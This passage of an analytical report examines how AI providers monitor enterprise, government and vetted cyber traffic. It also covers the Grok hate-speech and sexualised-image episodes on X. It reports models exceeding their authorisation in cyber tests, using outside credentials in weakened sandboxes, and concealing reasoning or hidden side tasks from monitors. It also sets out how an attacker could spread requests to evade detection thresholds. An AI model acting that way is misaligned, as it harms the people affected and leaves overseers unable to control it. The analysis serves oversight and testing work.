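Under both designs, some of the provider's software can read the content, since a scan has to decrypt what it examines. Cloud services can let a program use a key without giving anyone a copy, so the promise is technically plausible. But customers still need to trust that the software sends out no more than the provider claims. In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), calling the architecture feasible and verification the hard part.

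In the August preview, OpenAI described Private Retention as storage on its own infrastructure with keys that the customer controls, and said its staff have no copy. Its API documentation describes Private Retention as encrypted but doesn't specify who holds the keys. The documentation also allows human review if the law requires it. For such a review, either OpenAI can decrypt the content itself or it would need the customer's help.

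### Privacy settings can change the product

Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the basic way for software to call Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers who use EFS also can't start new batch jobs or run sessions in the hosted agent service. If they use their own encryption key with a covered model, they lose *structured outputs*, which makes replies fit a fixed format. A company that relied on this feature to send Claude's answers to another program would need another way to check the format.

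In its September announcement, Anthropic promised that none of the EFS options would change the model's behaviour. Even if that is true of the model, a customer's product can behave differently if it loses a tool or a format check. A developer could find such differences before release by running its tests on invented conversations with EFS switched on, so it wouldn't need any customer's data.

EFS customers do not all have the same arrangement, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. One firm could use its own storage but still let Anthropic's staff review flagged content, while another could exclude them. A single safety result for "EFS traffic" would therefore combine traffic that receives different amounts of human oversight.

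Anthropic's older form of ZDR, now called Legacy ZDR, also has an exception for conversations that its automated systems flag, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years. The documentation applies this exception to "ZDR" arrangements in general and doesn't make clear how it fits with the promise that EFS content stays in the customer's storage.

### Bedrock and Google Cloud

For customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, the first question is which company is the *data processor*, meaning the one that handles the data on the customer's behalf. The processor can differ even within one cloud.

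| Route to Claude | Data processor | Who runs EFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Not available when the beta opened |

Amazon offers the same models through two routes. Under the June rule, Anthropic received the 30-day record on one route, while Amazon kept it on the other. Google also kept the record for its own service in its own environment, so the rule never gave Anthropic direct possession of all the traffic to its covered models. Anthropic refers customers to Amazon and Google for other retention rules on the two services where those companies kept the record.

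With EFS, Amazon and Google operate the safeguards on their own services, and Help Net Security reports that the entire data flow stays in their environments. It is unclear whether Anthropic receives alerts from these safeguards. Turow told Metz that Anthropic would get an alert when software run by the cloud service found a problem, but the "data flow" Help Net Security describes could mean only the customer's content or could also include the alerts.

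The answer affects how quickly Anthropic can learn from attacks. Suppose Norvane's thief uses one key on Bedrock and another on Claude Platform on AWS. If Anthropic hears only about the second, it sees half the operation and may underestimate it. When Anthropic discovers a new attack method, Amazon and Google also need to run the updated detector before it can protect their customers. A developer could check whether every route detects the same attack by sending a simulated one through each and comparing the alerts, without looking at any real traffic.

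### The arguments for and against keeping content

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that they need to compare requests to detect some misuse, such as the espionage operation against about 50 organisations. They disagreed about who should hold the content.

One of Anthropic's June examples, an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, gives weaker support for storing prompts. Even under its older ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. The attacker will probably trigger those classifiers many times, and many flags on one account are suspicious even without the prompts. Norvane's thief is a much better argument for retention, because his requests may cause no flags.

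The argument for keeping content doesn't settle how long to keep it. As Help Net Security notes, Anthropic argues for a "meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days in particular, and doesn't disclose how much traffic EFS examines at once. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if it finds at least *m* related requests within a window of *W* days. An attacker who spreads *n* requests evenly over *D* days, where *D* is longer than the window, puts about *nW*/*D* of them into each window. He avoids the alarm if

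*D* > *nW* / *m*.

To send 60 requests without setting off an alarm at 20, the attacker needs more than three times the length of the window: more than three days for a one-day window, three weeks for a one-week window, or 90 days for a 30-day window. A longer window slows a patient attacker and gives Norvane more time to notice the theft or replace the key, but it can't stop him. Real detectors also check what the requests contain as well as their number, so one revealing request could expose him much sooner.

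He may do better by spreading the work across victims. If he has keys from five companies and sends 12 requests through each, no company's record will reach 20, however long the window is. Anthropic could have compared all 60 requests if they were on its own servers, but under EFS they sit in five separate accounts under five sets of keys. Anthropic says EFS was designed to monitor "across time and accounts", but doesn't explain whether that includes accounts belonging to different customers.

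If it doesn't, EFS no longer serves part of the June rule's purpose. Anthropic could compare alerts from different customers, but in this example there are none to compare. The danger is realistic, since a hacktivist had already run a month-long campaign using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

Customers have good reasons not to let the provider keep their traffic. A second copy of sensitive data gives attackers another place to steal it from. Customers' staff may also be better at clearing false alarms, because they know things that a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the company has hired someone to attack its systems that week. But a bank's security team sees only attacks on that bank, whereas Anthropic's investigators can recognise a method they have already seen elsewhere.

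Customers also have to handle Safety Cases themselves. A large bank has people who review security alerts around the clock, but a small law firm may have nobody. If both receive a Safety Case on a Friday evening, the firm might not read it until Monday. EFS would then protect the firm much less than the bank, even though the software works equally well in both.

In August, Gogia described the dispute as one between Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate a case, and OpenAI, which wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. By November, Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. OpenAI's promise of ZDR is also less firm than its August announcement suggests, because the company can still withdraw ZDR from individual customers and keep their content. The remaining difference is that Anthropic requires retention for a whole class of models,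 while OpenAI reserves the right to require it customer by customer.

### Can this traffic still improve safety tests?

Both systems seem likely to find familiar kinds of misuse but contribute little to new tests. If the developer never receives the content, its testers can't turn it into test prompts or notice unanticipated harms. This is an inference from the published designs, and neither company has reported it as a result. Some parts of the inference are more convincing than others.

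A provider largely can't build test sets from enterprise traffic it doesn't keep. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation needs real conversations for a new model to continue, and the published ChatGPT study already left out Enterprise and API traffic. A Safety Case can't fill that gap. If Anthropic learns only that an account showed signs of a cyberattack, its testers can invent a similar attack, but they won't know which harmless-looking requests the real attacker used. Anthropic has also promised not to use EFS data to train models or classifiers, so the detector's mistakes don't automatically become training examples for the next one.

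The systems may be able to detect unforeseen harms. A language model that reads many requests may flag something its instructions don't mention, as Anthropic's earlier monitoring of computer use did when it detected attempts to buy explosive precursors. EFS also checks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, which is a broad category. But an alert may carry only a general label, which could make a new kind of harm look like an old one.

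Many harms wouldn't trigger an alert. Suppose Norvane uses Claude to combine reports of side effects, and Claude sometimes treats two patients with the same initials as one person, so a case of liver failure disappears from the total. Nobody has attacked anything, and the model has stayed within its permissions, so a detector for serious misuse wouldn't flag the error. A test before release could easily catch it if someone thought to include two patients with the same initials. Otherwise, Norvane's staff would have to discover it and tell Anthropic.

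Customers can send content back to the developer, but the cases they choose to share may be unrepresentative. Suppose 200 alerts consist of 80 real attacks and 120 false alarms. Customers share the content of half the false alarms, because they want their accounts restored, but only 5% of the real attacks, because those are embarrassing. The developer would receive 60 false alarms and 4 attacks, so attacks would make up about 6% of the shared cases, compared with 40% of all alerts. A developer that adjusted its detector to fit the shared cases might make it far too lenient.

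OpenAI's Private Retention could allow a broader search. For its Decisions API, which follows the same policy, OpenAI may keep "a sample of requests" as well as flagged content for automated review. A sample that includes unflagged requests could reveal problems that the classifiers miss, if OpenAI sets its software to look for them. Staff still couldn't read the examples, so they would have trouble telling a new fault in the model from a mistake by the review software.

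A better solution would be for Norvane to test a new model inside its own cloud account before switching to it. Norvane could have the model answer last month's requests, grade the replies, and send the developer only the number of failures of each type. If several hundred companies did this, the developer could add noise to the totals, as Google's Urania does with conversation topics, and publish error rates for enterprise use without seeing any prompts. Norvane would need its own readable log or permission to use the sealed records for testing. Neither company has announced such a scheme, and Anthropic's promise to use EFS data only for safety monitoring might have to change first.

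Demand for privacy may soon make this more important. Metz reports that OpenAI is alpha testing *private inference*, which would hide prompts and responses from the company while its systems process them. Live safety filters would then have to run inside the same protected environment. If a filter wrongly blocked Norvane's drug-safety reports, OpenAI might see a rise in blocked requests but would need Norvane to explain what was in them.

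## Government networks and vetted access

A bank that stores its own prompts still gets a model with the usual safety filters. Some government agencies and security teams get looser filters, because the usual ones would block much of their legitimate work. The developer may also be unable to see how they use the model, as with the public health analyst in the opening example, whose agency keeps the logs.

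### OpenAI's classified agreement

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". To enforce these limits, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, operates and updates the filters itself, and keeps security-cleared staff "in the loop".

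The contract terms that OpenAI quotes are weaker than its list. They allow "all lawful purposes", and they forbid the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department could later relax its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The quoted text gives a date for one directive, on testing autonomous systems, but not for the policies on human control. Other clauses may settle whether later policy changes would apply.

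Keeping the model in the cloud is a firmer barrier, because a drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a data centre. But a connected drone could still receive its targets from the cloud, so OpenAI would need its filters and staff to catch that use.

Surveillance is harder to catch. In March, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking US persons, including with personal data that the department buys commercially. Suppose an analyst gives the model location records for 3,000 phones and asks which were near two meetings. A filter can recognise a request to track people, but it can't tell from the text whether the phones belong to Americans, where the records came from, or whether the analyst has a lawful purpose. A cleared researcher would need the case file to find out, and a security clearance doesn't automatically give access to every file. OpenAI's claim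 that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines therefore seems too confident for surveillance.

OpenAI's post also leaves out how long anyone keeps the prompts and responses, whether the cleared staff can read them, and who learns of an alarm.

### Anthropic's dispute with the department

Anthropic has had models on classified government networks since June 2024. In a statement quoted in Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO Stands Firm Against Pentagon AI Demands*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company's defence contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove safeguards.

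The label arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and announced a court challenge. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that the legal fight was still going on when Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to its product for government agencies. Anthropic's head of public sector also said that Mythos and Opus would become available "on the high side", which usually means classified networks.

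Public debate has focused on which uses to permit, and much less on who would notice a forbidden one. OpenAI does raise enforcement, claiming that other labs reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's advertising lends this some support, saying that its custom Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". But an intelligence officer needs a model that will read a secret report, and a model that does so may still have other safeguards. The customization matters more for testing, because if Claude Gov differs from the commercial model in its training as well as its filters, the commercial model's safety scores may not apply to it.

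Anthropic has since opened another, unclassified government channel. On 30 November it made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), approved customers can use it there on work subject to US arms-export rules, and US citizens operate the infrastructure.

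| | OpenAI, classified | Anthropic, classified | Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on use | Lawful purposes, with contract limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic's usage policy and the customer's access tier |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Classified government networks | Amazon Bedrock |
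| Can the developer's staff see traffic? | Cleared staff are "in the loop", but their access to content is undisclosed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who would detect a failure? | OpenAI's filters and staff; the department's role is undisclosed | Unclear | Probably Amazon's software and the agency |

The last entry is inferred from the terms on Bedrock, where vetted cyber customers must use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Amazon runs the safeguards there, and the customer is responsible for reviewing flagged content. GovCloud may have its own terms.

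### One model, two names, three configurations

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists what Fable, the public version, won't do. Fable can look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it passes penetration testing, exploit writing, scanning of compiled programs, and life sciences research and development to an Opus model. Mythos relaxes these limits for vetted users.

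The effect appears even on an ordinary coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since the two models have the same weights, the safeguards probably explain most of the gap, which a developer could easily mistake for a difference in ability.

The safety report for the pair adds a third configuration, in which Anthropic tested "Mythos 5.1" with no safeguards. Vetted customers get a version with permissive safeguards, so the results don't show what those safeguards would stop.

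Some of the results matter more for vetted users than for the public. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Penetration testers make such a claim at the start of every job, and an attacker posing as one would make the same claim.

### How security teams get in

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) has had three tiers since October 2026. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The last row gives Opus 5.5's results on CyScenarioBench, a test of multistage cyberattacks, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

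| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it unblocks | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which the US government helps to review |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
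| Main entry conditions | Identity check, multi-factor login, new API keys every week | Also background checks, company devices, proof of skill or past work | Also managed devices and proof of authority to test such systems |
| Attacks completed | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 67.6%, measured with no safeguards |

Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Firms need separate approval to use their access on behalf of clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly.

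Without CVP access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Mythos safety report lacks this kind of test, because Anthropic measured each tier with the safeguards set for it (or, for the top tier, with safeguards removed). The test is still small, and its 50 attempts aren't independent, because they were five tries at each of ten challenges. Even if they were independent, a filter that misses almost 6% of such attacks could still block all 50.

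The four completed attacks under Defense Access deserve more attention because an individual researcher can get this tier with a photo ID, a description of their security work and a paid subscription, and the tier is not supposed to allow a full attack. If an attacker's attempts were independent, an 8% chance of success per attempt would become a 34% chance of at least one success in five. The filters would block most of those attempts, which would give the provider plenty of warning if it was monitoring traffic.

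Help Net Security reports that any Claude Enterprise customer can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes. Anthropic limits what this product does instead of vetting its users. A test through the Mythos API would be weak evidence about Claude Security.

OpenAI has a counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, which AppSec Santa (2026) lists among April 2026 announcements. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for that model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies used different tasks, so the scores don't show which model is better. It is unclear whether OpenAI requires data retention for trusted access, although it can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from individual customers.

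Anthropic does make retention a condition, but customers who already have ZDR for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available. Some of the users with the fewest blocks may therefore also leave the fewest records, though Anthropic's live classifiers still run on their traffic. The rule is stricter in one respect on Google's own Claude service, where CVP customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic, whereas the thirty-day rule for ordinary customers left the record with Google.

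### The argument for trading blocks for monitoring

Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies retention on the ground that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. A fuller argument for matching fewer blocks with more monitoring might run like this:

1. A filter often can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's, because both may need the same exploit.
2. Among vetted users nearly all such requests come from defenders, so blocking them costs more than it prevents.
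3. A few attackers will still get in.
4. Monitoring can catch enough of them in time to limit the harm.
5. A provider that removes blocks should therefore add monitoring.

The claim about filters is convincing for exploits but less so for deploying ransomware, which Anthropic still blocks in real time under Red Team Access. There is also decent evidence that blocking defenders is harmful. Organisations with early access to Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, although 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026) notes that the organisations verified their own findings without an independent audit.

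Vetting can fail. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) describes reported concerns among US officials that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. These concerns were reportedly one reason for a government directive in June, after which Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers. Someone could also gain access with stolen credentials, and Anthropic's weekly key changes would shorten that access but not prevent it.

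How much monitoring the provider needs depends on how well the vetting works. Expected harm per request is

π(1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)*h*,

where π is the share of requests that are malicious, *b* the share of those that filters block, *m* the share of the rest that monitoring stops in time, and *h* the average damage from each one that succeeds.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 1,000 requests in a public channel is malicious, filters block 95% of these, and monitoring stops 20% of the rest. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious and 4 succeed. In a vetted channel with no blocks, suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is malicious, or 10 in 100,000. Monitoring then has to stop 60% of them for only 4 to succeed. If each success does three times as much damage because the attacker gets a complete exploit, monitoring has to stop 87% to keep the total damage the same as in the public channel.

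The conclusion doesn't hold if vetting is good enough. If only 1 request in 50,000 were malicious, 2 of the 100,000 would be, and at equal damage the vetted channel would be safer than the public one even without monitoring. But a provider can't know that its vetting is this good unless it looks for failures, which is itself a reason to monitor.

The weakest claim is that monitoring can catch enough attackers. In a click-farm case, software can look for behaviour that is odd for a website tester. But everyone with Red Team Access is supposed to be breaking into computers, so an attacker's requests may look exactly like his colleagues'. They differ in whether the target's owner agreed. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but a monitor would need the list of approved targets to compare with what the model actually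 attacks.

Removing blocks can also remove evidence of attacks. An attacker triggers a filter in most attempts under Defense Access, but had none to trigger under Red Team Access. A provider could run the stricter filter in Red Team Access without enforcing it and record what it would have blocked, though most of the alarms in this tier would come from legitimate work.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Calling the evidence weak seems fair, since being able to do these things doesn't mean the model does them on real jobs.

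The argument also doesn't account for accidents, since a vetted, honest tester's agent can still attack the wrong machine. 凤凰网 reports that in 9 of 43 cyber experiments with Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the model go beyond its authorisation in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. Newer versions appear better behaved. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests, the share of scenarios in which the model used outside files or credentials fell from 39% with Mythos 5 to 21% with Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, though Mythos 5.2 also identifies scenarios as possible tests more often.

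Accidents strengthen the case for monitoring. They are also easier to monitor for, because an honest tester will gladly supply a list of approved targets and wants to know if the agent goes outside it.

### Classified work

A department that won't let a provider monitor its traffic should still be eligible for looser filters, because it can monitor its own staff and already has auditors and inspectors with the right clearances. Requiring the provider to do its own monitoring whenever it loosens filters is too strict, since it would deny the department those filters.

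The department would be good at catching a spy who used the model to copy secrets, but much less reliable at judging uses that its own leaders ordered. OpenAI's and Anthropic's red lines concern such uses, and Anthropic's dispute shows that a company and the department can disagree about the limits themselves. Somebody outside the chain of command, such as OpenAI's cleared researchers or an independent inspector, has to see enough of these uses to object.

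Even if cleared staff find a fault, they may be unable to describe it to the colleagues who build the commercial filters, so the same fault could continue to affect everyone outside that network. A department could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which facts may leave the network, such as the type of failure and an invented example that reproduces it.

### Twenty-five users

A small channel produces few failures to learn from. Suppose all 25 members of a team with Specialized Access give the model ten tasks each working day, or about 55,000 a year. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only a 42% chance of appearing in that year. If one vetted user in 1,000 is an attacker, this team has about a 2.5% chance of including one. A year without incidents would give almost no evidence of whether the monitoring works. The provider can pool results from many teams, but a team that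 tests flight software may have little in common with one that tests bank transfers.

One advantage of small numbers is that a reviewer could read summaries of all 250 daily tasks in about four hours, at one minute each. No provider could do that for a consumer app. If the customer supplies the reviewer, she should come from outside the team, because a member of such a small group may share an office with the attacker.

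### Tests to run inside the channel before use

Most of these problems can be studied without real traffic. A department or security firm could start by running an offensive benchmark through its own connection, with its own tier switched on, to check that the filters match what it was promised. It should also include ordinary defensive tasks, since Anthropic warns that its filters still block some work that the tiers allow. An agency that uses a custom model such as Claude Gov should also repeat the standard safety tests, including those on subjects unrelated to its work.

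To test for accidents, the customer could give the agent a list of approved machines on a practice network and leave some unapproved ones within reach. At the rate AISI saw with Mythos 5, a few dozen runs would almost certainly reveal the problem. A hundred clean, independent runs would suggest a rate below about 3%. That is still high for an agent that works near a power grid, so the customer would also want network controls that stop it from reaching unapproved machines.

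Monitoring also needs testing. Cleared testers could imitate a thief with a stolen login, or use invented records to imitate an analyst who tracks Americans' phones, without telling the people who handle alarms. They would measure how many attempts raised an alarm, how long each alarm took to reach someone with the power to stop the account, and whether that person did so. A small team would learn far more this way than by waiting for a real attacker.

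Governments already have staff who can do some of this. Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, early versions of its classifiers against jailbreaks, and their testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. With clearances, the same testers could attack the filters on a classified network. OpenAI's contract is a partial precedent because it cites the directive that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. An office tool that helps analysts search phone records may fall outside that requirement, in which case the department would have to choose to test it.

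## Grok on X: a channel measured from outside

Almost nobody outside the agency can check what a model writes on a classified network. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is at the other extreme when people use it on X, the social network that the same company owns. A user mentions Grok's account in a post and the account replies in public, so outsiders can collect both the requests and the replies. For most chatbots, they depend on the provider's figures or on an old collection such as WildChat. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), for example, assesses how well Grok checked facts for X users in the first days of that war.

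Such a sample covers only one channel. Grok also has a website and a mobile app, where conversations are private unless the user shares them. Even on X, outsiders can't observe the filters or the software between the model and the site.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

xAI updated the software behind Grok's account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The next day, the account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI switched the bot off.

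According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored some old instructions. Engineers ran experiments to find out which ones mattered and identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The third told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which meant adding more hate speech to threads that already contained it.

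xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. That is convincing as an account of what set off the replies, but the model still had to write them. A model with stronger training against hate speech might have received the same three lines and refused to go along. xAI could find out by giving the lines and the same threads to several models, but its explanation mentions no such comparison. Its first message about the episode had also credited "millions of users on X" with helping it to "update the model", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports.

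A test of the bare model through the API would have missed the problem, because it would have lacked both the three lines and a hostile thread. A few dozen runs of the finished bot on hostile threads would probably have found it, but only if xAI had repeated them after the update. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks whether xAI's evaluations before its updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown any sign of antisemitism. That is a fair question, but even a thorough test before 4 July couldn't have covered a change that xAI made on 7 July.

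Grok produced Holocaust denial after the May update. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to stop anyone from changing the prompts without review. In July the bad instructions came through a code update, which a review of prompt changes may not have covered.

Grok's replies were public, and xAI noticed the ones praising Hitler within hours. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose its server faults later that summer, but praise for Hitler is also much easier to recognise than slightly worse code.

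### From 20,000 images to three million

In December 2025, X users increasingly replied to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress the person or put them in a sexual pose. Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly. Most of the people in them were women, and some were children. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that plain requests were enough to get such pictures and that 95% of the mentions of Grok in its dataset were replies to someone else's post.

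A tester could have typed one such request before release and found that Grok complied. The scale was harder to foresee. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Over nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. These counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from a company that collects posts on X.

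The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, estimated how many of the images were sexualised. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It then labelled them with AI-assisted classification and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). If *k* of the *n* sampled images match the definition, and Grok posted *N* images in all, the estimated total is

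*T* = *N* × *k* / *n*.

Each sampled image therefore stands for about 231 posted ones. Because another random sample would have contained slightly different images, the estimate has a margin of error. At the usual 95% level, with *p* = *k*/*n*, this is

± 1.96 × *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The counts in the table come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the margins are calculated from this formula.

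| | All sexualised images | Sexualised images of children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in the sample | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65% | 0.5% |
| Estimated total | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |
| Margin of sampling error | ±31,000 (1%) | ±4,500 (19%) |

The estimate for children, 23,338, is much less precise because it rests on 101 images. It is better given as roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

For the larger estimate, the definition matters far more than sampling error.

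| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% (1.8 million) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% (3 million) |

The gap between 41% and 65% is about 36 times CCDH's margin of sampling error. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH included men and children, and counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so the total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures Grok made from text alone.

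Three million is therefore not an estimate of the number of victims, or even of the images made without consent. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH gave no figure for consent. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, tried to count only nonconsensual images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes Copyleaks' estimate of roughly one a minute on 31 December, in the stream of images it observed. CCDH's average was 190 a minute. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, and some from Copyleaks counting only the images it observed, which makes its figure a minimum.

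### Labels, deletions and uneven days

Labelling mistakes matter most for the rare category, as in OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. If the software missed 5% of sexualised images and wrongly marked 5% of the others as sexualised, correcting for both errors would raise the total of three million by only about 80,000. But if it wrongly marked one image in 1,000 as a sexualised image of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, and the estimate would fall from 23,000 to under 19,000.

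CCDH's manual review should have removed many such mistakes. It would reveal what the software had missed only if the reviewers also looked at images the software hadn't flagged. Age is especially hard to judge. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 2% of the sampled images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini estimated the ages, and the 2% includes images that weren't sexualised, so it isn't evidence that CCDH's 0.5% was too low.

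Deleted posts can cause a much larger error. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that by 15 January only 29 of CCDH's 101 images of children were still in public posts. A researcher who started collecting that day and found only those 29 would have estimated about 6,700 images by the same calculation, instead of 23,000. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because X presumably removes the worst posts first. CCDH's own count is also too low if some posts disappeared before it collected them. However, Engadget reports that image files could still be available at their direct addresses after the posts were removed.

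A sample also has to reflect how traffic changes from day to day. Suppose Grok posts 50,000 images on Tuesday, 20% of them sexualised, and 500,000 on Wednesday, 60% of them sexualised. A researcher who collects 1,000 images each day and pools them would estimate that 40% of the 550,000 images, or 220,000, are sexualised. The true total is 10,000 + 300,000 = 310,000, which she would get by weighting each day's percentage by the number of images posted that day. For the same reason, AI Forensics' 53% is not a reliable estimate for the first week of January, because most of its sample comes from before the surge.

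### The same requests elsewhere

X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The restriction also applied to paying users.

In AI Forensics' samples from X, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to under 10% on 13–14 January. AI Forensics takes this as a sign of new safeguards, which seems likely, but the mix of users had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards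 and one-piece swimsuits.

People could still get images elsewhere that the account refused to make. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could edit images despite the paywall. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that anyone could make such images on Grok's website without logging in, and that any age check only required ticking a box. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that X's restrictions didn't cover the website or the app.

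Reuters journalists also told Grok that the people in the photos hadn't consented, and still received sexualised images. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* mentions these tests but doesn't give their date or the version of Grok tested, so it's hard to tell which safeguard failed.

Results can also depend on the user's location. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothes worldwide, but blocked newly generated ones only where they are illegal. Journalists in two countries could therefore get different results from the same request on the same day.

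This may help explain a disagreement about the standalone service. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, wrote in October that xAI had restricted such images there around the time the regulator opened its investigation in January. xAI may have introduced the restrictions after Conger and colleagues wrote, or they may have worked better in some countries than in others.

### Private use

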